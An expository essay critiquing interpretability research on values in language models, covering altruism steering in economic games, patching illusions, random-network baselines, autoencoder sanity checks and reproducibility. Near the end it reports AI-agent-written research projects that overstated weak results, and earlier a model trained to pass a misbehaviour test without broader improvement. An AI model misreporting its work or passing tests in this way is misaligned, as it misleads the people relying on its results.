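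Stable giving doesn't prove that a model has a value either. Claude 3 Haiku might split everything equally because equal splits are a common answer to questions about dividing things. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may rely on fairness as a safe answer. A model that weighs equality should also do so in tasks that don't look like sharing games, such as scheduling unpopular shifts for a group of workers.

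Training that appears to give a model a value may change only some of its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers who studied such a model only in those contexts might find a real mechanism and show that the model uses it, but still be wrong to say that it carries the value.

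In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The model then did better on the test, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved behaviour more widely. So models can acquire broader dispositions, though good results on one kind of test don't show that they have.

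Researchers can include this check when they search for a component. For example, they could select honesty heads using TruthfulQA, then mask them while the model reports the results of a failed task or describes a product it has reason to recommend. If masking makes the model less honest only on trivia questions, the heads probably help it answer trivia.

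## Features and steering vectors in economic games

The altruism study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the 2003 brain imaging study of the ultimatum game. In that study, Sanfey and colleagues compared brain activity during unfair and fair offers, named the regions that differed, and used earlier findings to interpret them. Zhang and colleagues compared a language model's activations while it played a generous character and a selfish one, identified the features that differed, and labelled them by what else activates them. They then changed the features to see whether the choices changed, which a scanner doesn't allow.

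### A difference of one word

The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, and asked it to divide $100 with another player by answering with a whole number. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. They ran each prompt once, took the ten most probable next tokens, and averaged those that were amounts from 0 to 100, weighting each by its probability.

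The model gave away 49.1 percent when prompted as a generous player, 22.1 percent when prompted as a selfish one, and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither adjective. The word "selfish" lowered giving by 24.3 points, while "generous" raised it by only 2.7, so "selfish" accounts for nearly all of the 27-point difference. The features that differ between the two prompts may have more to do with playing a selfish character on request than with the generosity the model shows without being asked.

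To find those features, the researchers recorded the running vector h at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer, and subtracted one from the other:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then measured how far δ points along the direction d of each sparse autoencoder feature:

A = δ · d

They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced the adjectives with "prosocial" and "egoistic", or reworded the request. They kept a feature only if A had the same sign in every pair and the feature was active in at least one prompt of each pair. Of these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average size of A, or 0.024 percent of all features. The selected features were most common in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

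This screening is good at removing features that respond to a particular sum or adjective, but it can't remove features that respond to a difference that all nine pairs share. In each pair, one prompt calls for a larger number than the other, so a feature meaning "the answer will be a small number" would pass as easily as one for selfishness.

### Labels from benchmarks and from words

Zhang and colleagues labelled the features in two ways. For one, they borrowed psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive judgement ("System 1") and slower, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). They gave the model 90 questions of each kind, drawn from six benchmarks. The System 1 questions concern common misconceptions, stereotypes and the sentiment of film reviews. The System 2 questions include school mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia that takes several steps. The researchers counted the questions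 of each kind on which a feature was active, S₁ and S₂, and computed

D = (S₂ − S₁)/(S₂ + S₁)

A feature that is active on 40 System 2 questions and 10 System 1 questions has a D of 0.6. The researchers ranked the features by D and called the bottom third System 1 features (327 of them) and the top third System 2 features (328). These 655 features make up two thirds of the ranking, so the researchers seem to have ranked only about 983 of the 2,048 features. Perhaps the others were active on none of the 180 questions, which would leave D undefined.

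The other labels come from the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output weights to show which words the feature makes more likely. If any of a feature's top ten words appeared on a handmade list, the feature got that list's label. Words such as "zero", "minimal" and "bottom" indicated self-interest, and "split", "half" and "50" indicated fairness. Two further lists covered positive and negative sentiment. Of the features that matched one of the first two lists, 67.4 percent were labeled self-interest and 32.6 percent fairness. Most of the fairness features were also System 2 features.

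Some of these matches are loose. One feature counted as a fairness feature, in layer 24, makes "middle", "central" and the Czech word for "middle" more likely. Another, counted as self-interested, is in layer 19 and makes "bottom", "worse" and "worst" more likely.

### What does "System 2" mean here?

A researcher who concludes that a feature takes part in deliberation because reasoning questions activate it is making a reverse inference, like one who concludes that someone feels disgust because their insula is active. Zhang and colleagues caution that their labels summarise activity on benchmarks and "do not imply that the model implements human-like dual-process cognition". In their discussion, however, they suggest that fairness may be more closely associated with deliberate processing than with automatic responses, and connect this to the theory that people need cognitive control to act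 prosocially. Brain stimulation experiments on the DLPFC tested a version of that theory and gave it only uncertain support.

The ranking can't show whether a System 2 group exists, because any ranking has a top third. Even if D varied among the features only by chance, the same procedure would produce about 328 System 2 features.

Cutting the list into thirds also limits how informative the label can be. As an invented example, suppose that 98 of the 983 ranked features, or 10 percent, really contribute to deliberation, and that 80 percent of those end up in the top third. That makes 79 features. The other 249 places in the top third go to features that do something else, which is 28 percent of the remaining 885. The Bayes factor is then

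0.80/0.28 ≈ 2.8

The label raises the probability that a feature contributes to deliberation from 10 to 24 percent, which is weak evidence by the convention that Poldrack used for Broca's area. Because the top third of ranked features get the label, it could at most triple the probability, to 30 percent, even if every deliberative feature received it.

The System 2 label has another plausible explanation. The mathematics questions are full of numbers and sums of money. In one, Janet sells her ducks' eggs for $2 each, and in another a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much white fiber". The System 1 questions mostly ask for a judgement in words. A feature that helps the model handle quantities, or the idea of a half, would therefore tend to rank as a System 2 feature. This would explain why so many "fairness" features are in that group, since the fairness list includes "half",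 "equal", "40", "50" and "60".

The dictator game leaves little room for deliberation in the everyday sense. The model answers with a number straight away, so any reasoning has to happen in a single pass through its 32 layers. Deliberation is still possible, but before looking at any evidence, we should think it less likely than if the model wrote out its reasons.

### Patching and steering the features

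Zhang and colleagues next used activation patching. While the model ran on the generous prompt, they replaced the values of chosen features with those from the selfish prompt, and then did the reverse. Patching all 2,048 candidate features moved the model's giving strongly towards its level under the other prompt. Patching only the 655 labelled features had nearly the same effect, while patching the 1,393 unlabelled ones had little effect.

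| Features given their "selfish" values under the generous prompt | Fall in average giving |
|---|---|
| System 2 features | 10.3 points |
| System 1 features | 1.0 point |
| As many random unlabelled candidates | 0.6 points |

It isn't surprising that patching the whole set worked, because the researchers chose the features that differed most between the two runs, and copying enough of one run into another eventually reproduces the first run's answer. The comparison between groups is more informative. The System 2 features alone account for 10.3 points of the 27-point gap between the generous and selfish prompts, while the random candidates account for almost none of it.

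But the groups may differ in more than their labels. System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 20, and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26, closer to the output. The researchers matched the random features to the others in number, but not by layer or by how much their values differ between the prompts. If the random features' values differ less, patching them will have less effect, whatever they represent.

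Patching the features on the self-interest and fairness lists also changed how much the model gave, while patching the sentiment features had little effect. This suggests that the model's choices in this game don't depend much on emotional language. The result is weaker evidence about fairness, because the researchers identified those features by the words they tended to promote, such as "0", "half" and "50". We would expect such features to matter in a game where typical answers are "0" and "50".

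For steering, the researchers combined the 655 labelled features into one vector per layer:

f = α Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

Here Δfᵢ is the difference in feature i's activity between the generous and selfish prompts, and α sets the strength. With f added while the model ran on the neutral prompt, raising α moved the answers towards an equal split, and making it negative moved them towards zero. This result is more convincing than the patching result, because the neutral prompt doesn't assign the model a character.

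### Does the vector work in other games?

If the features represent altruism, they should affect other choices that depend on it. Zhang and colleagues tested the same vector in an ultimatum game, a trust game, a public goods game, and dictator games in which the recipient got either 25 cents or $4 for each dollar given up. In the public goods game, four players each have $20, and every dollar contributed pays each of the four 50 cents.

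In all of these games, the model gave, contributed or invested more with α at 1 and less with α at −1. As the investor in the trust game, it sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering. The vector therefore reflects more than the wording of one game.

It is less clear that the effect is altruism. A responder in the ultimatum game who cares about the proposer's payoff should accept almost any offer, since rejection costs both players money. Yet positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept. This fits a concern for equal splits, or a tendency to answer with numbers nearer to 50, better than it fits generosity.

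The unsteered model also behaved oddly. It gave 46.4 percent in the dictator game but sent only 16.4 percent in the trust game, where the money triples and some of it may come back. A player who values the other's welfare has more reason to send money in the trust game. So one might doubt, before asking where Llama's altruism is located, that Llama has a disposition stable enough to count as a value in the sense used here.

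To check that the vector doesn't simply change the numbers in the model's answers, the researchers also steered the model on three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The quick answer for the price of the ball is $2, but the correct answer is $1. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to the three questions.

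These questions are a weak control because each has one correct answer. If the model already gives that answer a probability near 1, steering it towards other numbers may not change its output. In the dictator game, many answers are acceptable, so weak steering can change the output. A better control would be an open question about quantities that involves nobody else, such as how to divide 100 minutes between reading and exercise.

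Zhang and colleagues steered the model on two similar questions. In one, it divided $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that would either double the money or lose it. In the other, it divided $100 between today and an investment paying 10 percent after a year. A supplementary figure shows the resulting distributions, but the text gives neither the direction nor the size of any effect. They included these tasks as a further application, not as a control, because people's social preferences correlate with their attitudes to risk and time. The tasks would still make a better control than the bat-and-ball problem. If the vector changed these answers as much as it changed the amount the model gave away, it would be hard to call it a vector for altruism.

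*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a lottery game in which agents preferred the risky option only once its reward reached about 125 tokens. Boosting sparse autoencoder features associated with risk changed their choices. Steering had the clearest advantage over prompting in this game, while for altruism strong prompts worked about as well as steering. A direct test of specificity would check whether a risk vector changes gifts and whether an altruism vector changes gambles.

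### Sounding generous and acting generously

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a vector that doesn't come from a game. They had Qwen answer 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues, both with instructions to be altruistic and with instructions to be self-interested. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the self-interested answer scored below 50. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer, at layer 20 of 28.

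Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 of $100 in the dictator game. With a steering strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. The vector came from advice about dilemmas but still changed how much money Qwen gave, which is good evidence that it captures something broader than the wording of a game. The instructions behind the vector may still contribute, as they did for the prompted values in the previous section.

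Steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games unexpectedly went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so subtracting one doesn't add the other. Another possibility is that strong steering takes the activations outside their usual range. The answers became less coherent at high strengths in both directions, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or gave a reason that didn't match its choice.

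The model's wording changed with the steering strength. In the dictator game, it used "utility" 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3, where it used "kind" about once per answer. Changes in wording don't always match changes in choice. In a game where the model could compensate someone it had harmed, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the altruism in its answers tripled as the strength increased from 0 to 5, but the model's payments rose by only half.

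Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in games where the other player had behaved badly. Steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game and in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner. In the trust game, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence, then sent a cautious sum of around $30. The unsteered model wrote more about the other player's difficulties and the possible gains.

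A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the vector represents forgiveness. GPT-4.1-mini had also helped select the examples used to derive the vector, so the vector may partly capture whatever that judge rates as forgiving. Games help here because they record a choice separately from the text around it.

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's predictions about others. Steering with these vectors changed its predictions about the other player more than steering with the vector for its own altruism did. The rise in Llama's trust game investments from 16.4 to 43.2 percent could reflect greater altruism or a higher expected return. Researchers could find out which by asking the steered model to predict how much the trustee will send back.

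### Sufficient, but not the only way

Both studies show that changing certain activations is enough to change a choice, but they don't show that the model ordinarily depends on those activations. A network may contain several pathways that can each produce a behaviour on their own, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Successfully steering one of these pathways doesn't reveal the others.

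Switching the features off under the neutral prompt would test whether ordinary giving depends on them, but the result could understate how much it does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single attention heads on the kind of text that models train on, and found that later components partly compensated for the missing head. This self-repair was noisy, and its amount varied from head to head. So if giving fell by 5 points after an ablation, the features might normally contribute more than 5 points.

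The word "repair" may be misleading, though. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that some later components constantly counteract an earlier one, and that ablating the earlier one just stops this. Suppose an earlier component raises the score of the answer "50" by 10, and a later one responds by lowering it by 4, for a net effect of 6. If a researcher deletes the earlier component, the later one has nothing to counteract, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The 4-point difference looks like repair, but nothing has adapted. On this account, ablation accurately measures a component's net effect but not its direct effect.

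How a network passes information along also affects whether a single ablation can find the relevant place. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a model tracked a changing state in two small algebraic systems. In both, researchers could redirect its later computation by editing one or two dimensions of its activations. For one system, cutting a single attention connection removed 94 percent of the effect. For the other, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69 percent. A compact direction can therefore steer well whether the mechanism is concentrated or scattered.

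### Patches that open another pathway

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units that simply returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units and the output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit affects the output. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

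Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs and the second doesn't differ, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces. The patch achieves this without changing the third unit, which carries the input to the output. It uses variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

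The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in the feed-forward step of one layer to reverse the model's preference between the names. Patching along this direction removed 46.7 percent of the preference, while patching the whole feed-forward step strengthened it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. A genuine direction should lose little of its effect in this test. The effect of a direction they found in the running vector fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

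*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such results are illusions. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the layer may contain two parts that both respond to the names and normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. But they find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. The disagreement is partly about whether two effects that always cancel are part of the model's computation.

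Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid this dispute by comparing every patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. If researchers split a state into parts at right angles to one another, then for small changes

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

One part of a model's state can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has an opposite effect. In a test with film reviews on a small Qwen model, a trained direction changed the answer three times as much as the whole state did, so the rest must have had an opposite effect about twice as large as the whole state's. The direction's effect was this large because its training rewarded large effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

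The altruism study does fairly well by these standards. Zhang and colleagues chose features by how they differed between prompts, not by how much they changed the output, and they worked on the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. The System 2 patch also changed giving by much less than the full difference between the prompts. Combining "selfish" values for some features with "generous" values for everything else is still a concern, because the model may never produce that mixture by itself, and its response may not reflect how it normally chooses.

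### Knowing where and being able to change it

Researchers often treat a successful intervention as confirmation that they found the right place. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in the model GPT-J, using facts such as that Paris is in France. To locate a fact, they disturbed the model's representation of the subject, restored the activations of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

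Across 652 facts, the correlation between recovery and edit success was −0.13 at the layer that editors normally use and near zero in most other layers. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the recovery for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8 percent.

The correlation is low partly because edits nearly always worked, which left little variation to explain. On average, they achieved 99 percent of the possible change at the usual layer and more than 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. This makes the lesson for values more serious, because if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success in one place is no evidence that the place held the fact. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that such an edit can also work by activating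 a dormant pathway.

Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures layer by layer in models that generate text differently, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that, in one model, training only the located layers corrected an agent's failures almost as well as training about five times as many parameters. It also states two rules for predicting when this would help in other models, but both failed.

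In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) applied the same procedure to five models that sometimes confuse plus and minus signs mid-calculation. In every model, the sign was mostly decided in the last quarter of the layers. Removing a single direction there corrected 13 of 14 new errors of one kind in Llama 3.3 70B, but almost none in Phi-4, where the location was equally clear. About 15 layers in Phi-4 contribute to the sign, and together they favour the chosen sign by a much larger margin than in Llama. From Llama alone, the researchers could easily have concluded that locating where a model decides the sign is enough to correct it.

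A small trial seems to be the easiest way to find out whether an intervention on a model will work. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that a weak test intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones much better than measurements of where the information was. This implies that where a model holds information and whether an intervention can control the model are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

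### From causal relevance to causal role

If further experiments confirm that the System 2 features affect how much Llama gives, that would make them causally relevant, but it wouldn't show what they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, the operation it performs. Their examples are self-repair and the zebra finches whose song broke down when researchers silenced a brain area the birds could sing without. In both, the result of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on the part researchers changed.

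The sign errors illustrate the difference. In Llama, Agarwal and colleagues found a late layer that strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write. In Qwen 2.5 72B, a layer at a similar depth pushes towards a minus regardless of the right answer, and another layer opposes it when the model writes a plus. The Llama layer and the first Qwen layer both help decide the sign, but the Llama layer amplifies a decision while the Qwen layer adds a fixed bias. The researchers could tell them apart only by checking what each layer contributed when the model wrote a plus and when it wrote a minus.

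To identify a role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they have in mind and work out what it predicts, including what should stay the same. The altruism features could have at least three roles. They might make the model weigh the other player's payoff, prefer equal payoffs, or favour numbers near 50. Positive steering should then have different effects:

| Role of the features | Smallest offer a responder accepts | Dividing $100 between a safe and a risky asset | Dictator game, $4 received per dollar given up |
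|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the other player's payoff | Falls | No change | Rises, possibly to $100 |
| Prefer equal payoffs | Rises | No change | Moves towards $20 |
| Favour numbers near 50 | Rises | Moves towards $50 | Moves towards $50 |

The last column uses the fact that a dictator who gives up $20 at this rate keeps $80 and hands over $80. When each dollar given up is worth only 25 cents, the dictator has to give up $80 to equalize payoffs, which leaves both players with $20. A preference for equality should push the model's answers towards 20 in the first game and 80 in the second, while a preference for the middle of the scale should push both towards 50.

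Zhang and colleagues ran all of these games. The rise in the smallest acceptable offer is evidence against the first role. They report that steering increased giving at both exchange rates, but distinguishing between the other two roles would require knowing what the answers were after steering and how the division between the safe and the risky asset changed.

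## Random baselines, repeated analyses and replication in interpretability

The dead salmon in the scanner could not have been thinking about people, so its brain "activity" had to be an artefact of the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same reasoning to language models. An untrained network has only random weights, so an analysis that finds a concept in it has not found a learned mechanism.

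The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at P < 0.05. They also trained a probe on the activations, and it classified new sentences more accurately than chance.

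A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which were weak and came from many tests. It wouldn't remove the probe's success, because sentiment can be read from untrained BERT's activations even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The network gives each word an arbitrary but fixed vector, so its activations depend on whether a sentence contains "wonderful" or "awful", and the probe can learn the difference from its labelled examples.

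### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a stricter comparison, in which they randomise the network's weights many times, repeat the whole analysis on each version, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

B is the number of randomised networks. With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a set this small can give a result that is significant at the 0.05 level.

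The researchers compared a trained BERT with 100 randomised versions on three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomised versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45 percent of the variation in location from the word vectors alone, and about 38 percent after the randomised layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the randomised ones, though by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

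These results show that accuracy above chance is poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though it may still have done so. The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything.

The same question applies to Ma and colleagues' honesty probes. If the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to use different words from the false ones, a probe on a randomised Llama might also score well above chance. Only the trained model's margin over that score could reflect something Llama learned about truth.

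### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, like the uncorrected correlations in untrained BERT.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as when researchers look for a single direction and the network uses something more complicated.
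- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: someone might, for example, take the probe's success on untrained BERT to mean that the network computes sentiment.

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks reveal many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to address because better measurements of the same kind don't help.

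The paper illustrates it with a tiny network, which we can adapt to fairness. Let the input x be 1 if a prompt asks for a fair split and 0 if it doesn't. Two internal units, A and B, each copy x. The output is 1, an even split, if at least one of the units is on. Suppose researchers want to know which units produce the even split, and test each possible answer by switching off all the other units:

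| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, A forced on | x = 0, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A and B both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations reproduce the network's normal behaviour, so no number of ordinary prompts can distinguish between them. Preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because it eliminates the correct one and leaves a tie between the other two. Ablating one unit at a time is also misleading, because switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, which makes each look irrelevant.

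Forcing a unit on when the input is 0 answers the question. We could see this easily because the network has two units and we knew how they worked. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

The altruism study relied on sparse autoencoders, which can also produce convincing results from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per autoencoder and use each label to predict where the feature would be active.

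In the largest model, the labels predicted the features of the trained and randomised networks about equally well. When Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, the labels were hardly better than chance. Regularities in the text can therefore be enough for an autoencoder to yield predictable features, as long as each word keeps the same vector, but arbitrary numbers are not enough.

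Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, whatever the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests they were more abstract. The standard score does not measure this difference. "Active on the word *fair*" accurately describes a feature that responds to that word, even if the feature has nothing to do with valuing fairness.

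Two earlier comparisons had favoured trained networks. In one, label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer networks, and in the other, autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. They claim that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have captured something a model learned in training, not that autoencoders never do so.

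Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder learns which activations switch each feature on and which direction the feature then adds to the reconstruction. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They trained these versions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model:

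| Autoencoder | Variation in activations reconstructed | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Switching-on pattern fixed at random | 60% | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. Labels for the version near a random start were also almost as accurate as those for the fully trained version (0.88 against 0.90). One of the partly random autoencoders had a feature labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

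Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. All the baselines came within about 7 percentage points of the trained autoencoders in a test of how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. But only the version kept near its random start came close on reconstruction and editing. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. At that limit, the component perpendicular to the starting direction is 0.6 times the direction's full length, so this version can still learn a good deal. Even the versions with a part fixed at random did well enough that a good score can't prove the features are real.

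In a second test, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Some directions occurred far more often than others. Three of four common types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43 percent. If real models are similar, an autoencoder may describe everyday vocabulary well but miss a consideration that seldom comes up.

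These experiments affect how we should interpret the altruism study's steering result. Zhang and colleagues steered with the part of the difference in activations between the generous and selfish prompts that 655 features captured. Any autoencoder that reconstructs activations well will also reconstruct most of the difference between two prompts, whatever its individual features mean. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the combined direction affects giving, but hardly any evidence that the individual features are labeled correctly.

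### 15,840 analyses of one task

In the brain imaging study with 70 teams, researchers reached different conclusions from the same scans. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is a similar study of a language model, GPT-2 Small, but one researcher ran every combination of settings. The model's task was to complete sentences about two people with the right name, as in the example of Mary, John and the milk.

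The aim was to find the model's circuit for this task, the subset of connections between its components that produces the answer. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections. Software scores each one by how much it seems to matter and keeps the highest-scoring. A researcher has to choose the prompts, how to calculate the scores, how to disable a connection, what to put in its place, how to measure success and how strict to be. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan in advance. The plan included 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard.

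A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part (few, a moderate number or many). The most common statements were:

| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, many components | 41.1% |
| Late layers, few components | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate number of components | 8.7% |
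| Late layers, many components | 6.5% |
| Early layers, few components | 6.3% |

The chance that two randomly chosen analyses produce the same statement is roughly the sum of the squares of each statement's share of the analyses, 0.411² + 0.285² + … ≈ 0.27, so they produce different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The two most common statements contradict each other about where the behaviour arises.

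No single choice explains the disagreement. If everyone used the same measure of success, 59.4 percent of pairs would still differ, and fixing any other choice would leave the figure at 70 percent or more. Drawing a different sample of prompts made almost no difference, so testing each circuit on more sentences probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

Much of the disagreement does come from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, 27 percent of pairs still differed. That average combines very different rates, as the figures for the full statement show. The last column is for circuits made by picking connections at random:

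| Connections in circuit | Analyses | Pairs that differ | Pairs that differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

On average, 27 percent of pairs of circuits from the software differed, compared with 42 percent of pairs of random circuits of equal size, so the software is detecting something about the model. Its advantage holds for circuits of up to 200 connections and reverses between 500 and 2,000. The reversal means little, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component in the model and so always gets the same description. The perfect agreement among the software's largest circuits is probably uninformative for the same reason, and it lowers the average to 27 percent.

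Mahale argues that the circuits are different mechanisms rather than different descriptions of one, because the median pair shared only 4 percent of their connections, and because circuits agreed on which sentences they got right hardly more often than chance (Cohen's κ = 0.015). The second point is weaker than it looks, because the smallest circuits completed only about half of the sentences correctly. Guessing between two names would achieve the same accuracy, and two sets of guesses would agree only about as often as chance predicts.

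A third of the 7,561 analyses produced these ten-connection circuits. Careful researchers would reject a circuit that performs no better than guessing, so 73 percent probably overstates how often they would disagree. But among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections, around half of all pairs still disagree, which is far too many for anyone to trust a single analysis.

The 70 teams' brain maps were much more alike than their conclusions. A circuit is like a map after thresholding, so the scores of all 32,491 connections might agree better than the selected circuits do. The study also has a single author and covers one small, old model and one grammatical task. When the paper appeared, Mahale had preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it. Researchers looking for the circuit for a value such as honesty have even more choices to make, because there is no agreed test for it as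 clear as choosing between two names.

### Running the code again

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and looks for the same finding in a new model or example. Of the 30 projects they applied it to, more than 90 percent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the plan, results and conclusions were consistent with each other.

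AI agents wrote 20 of the projects and people wrote 10, so these are not failure rates for published research. The standard was also strict, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. One of the checks was for duplicated code, and human experts usually disagreed with the agent about it. The human-written projects passed 79 percent of the individual checks, and the AI-written ones about 75 percent.

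Some of the failures were serious. A published project on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. One AI-written project included the claim that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose performance was −4.2 percent of the full model's. In another, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating a random one. None of the AI-written projects included adequate measures of uncertainty for its main results, compared with 60 percent of the human-written ones.

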